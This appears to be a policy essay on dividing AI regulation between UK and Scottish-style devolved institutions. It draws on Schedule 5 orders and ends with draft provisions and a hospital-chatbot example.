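MSPs rejected the bill on 17 March by 69 votes to 57, with one abstention, according to the Scottish Government's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* (2026). The exception lapsed after 7 May without being used, although it still appears in Schedule 5. If an MSP brought back the same bill, the two governments would have to start again with a new order.

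The formal stages took 12 weeks, but the whole process took more than 17 months from the Scottish Government's warning. The order for the independence referendum took about four months from the political agreement of October 2012. The Scotland Act 2016, which changed the list by statute, spent ten months in Parliament. These examples suggest that an agreed change takes at least about three or four months, and that reaching agreement can take much longer. AI companies may release several new models in that time.

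Neither parliament can amend a draft order, so a mistake in the text means starting again or accepting it. UK ministers are also wary of frequent changes, and one told the Lords that changing the Scotland Act could create "an expectation of incremental adjustment" (Parallel Parliament, *Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026 Debate*, 2026). SPICe Spotlight reports that during the talks the UK Government wanted to keep changes to competence to a minimum and leave what it could to section 104 orders. These orders change reserved law as a consequence of a Scottish Act, and only the UK Parliament considers them.

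This caution is reasonable for a constitutional document, but it means that amendments alone cannot keep the list up to date with AI. The list should contain only the parts of the boundary that are likely to last. Anything that will change every year or two, such as thresholds and testing methods, belongs in regulations.

The committee notes that an order under section 63 of the Scotland Act can make Scottish ministers responsible for carrying out a reserved policy without changing the reserved list. A similar order could let regional inspectors check a general-purpose model used in a hospital, but it would not let the regional parliament change the law they applied.

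### A possible draft

Reserving general-purpose models seems the best starting point, because it gives the national level the work that regions would find hardest. The entry would need several general provisions to go with it:

- **Public services.** "This Schedule does not reserve conditions on the use of AI by a regional public authority in its devolved functions, if they do not modify data protection law."
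- **Adapted software.** "This Schedule does not reserve the safety of software that a regional public authority adapts for its own use."
- **Cooperation.** "The national regulator must give regional authorities its test results in confidence, and must reply to a report of a fault within 30 days."
- **Treaties.** "This Schedule does not reserve the implementation of international obligations on AI in devolved functions."
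- **Review.** "Every five years, both governments must report to their parliaments on whether these provisions need to change."

Under this draft, the region could require a nurse to check the chatbot's advice to anyone with chest pain. It could also set safety rules for the adapted version, which would close the gap in the device rules. If the mistake came from the original model, the national regulator could order the company to correct it for every customer, while the region would deal with a mistake that came from the health service's own training. Sometimes both would have contributed, and the two regulators would have to investigate together.
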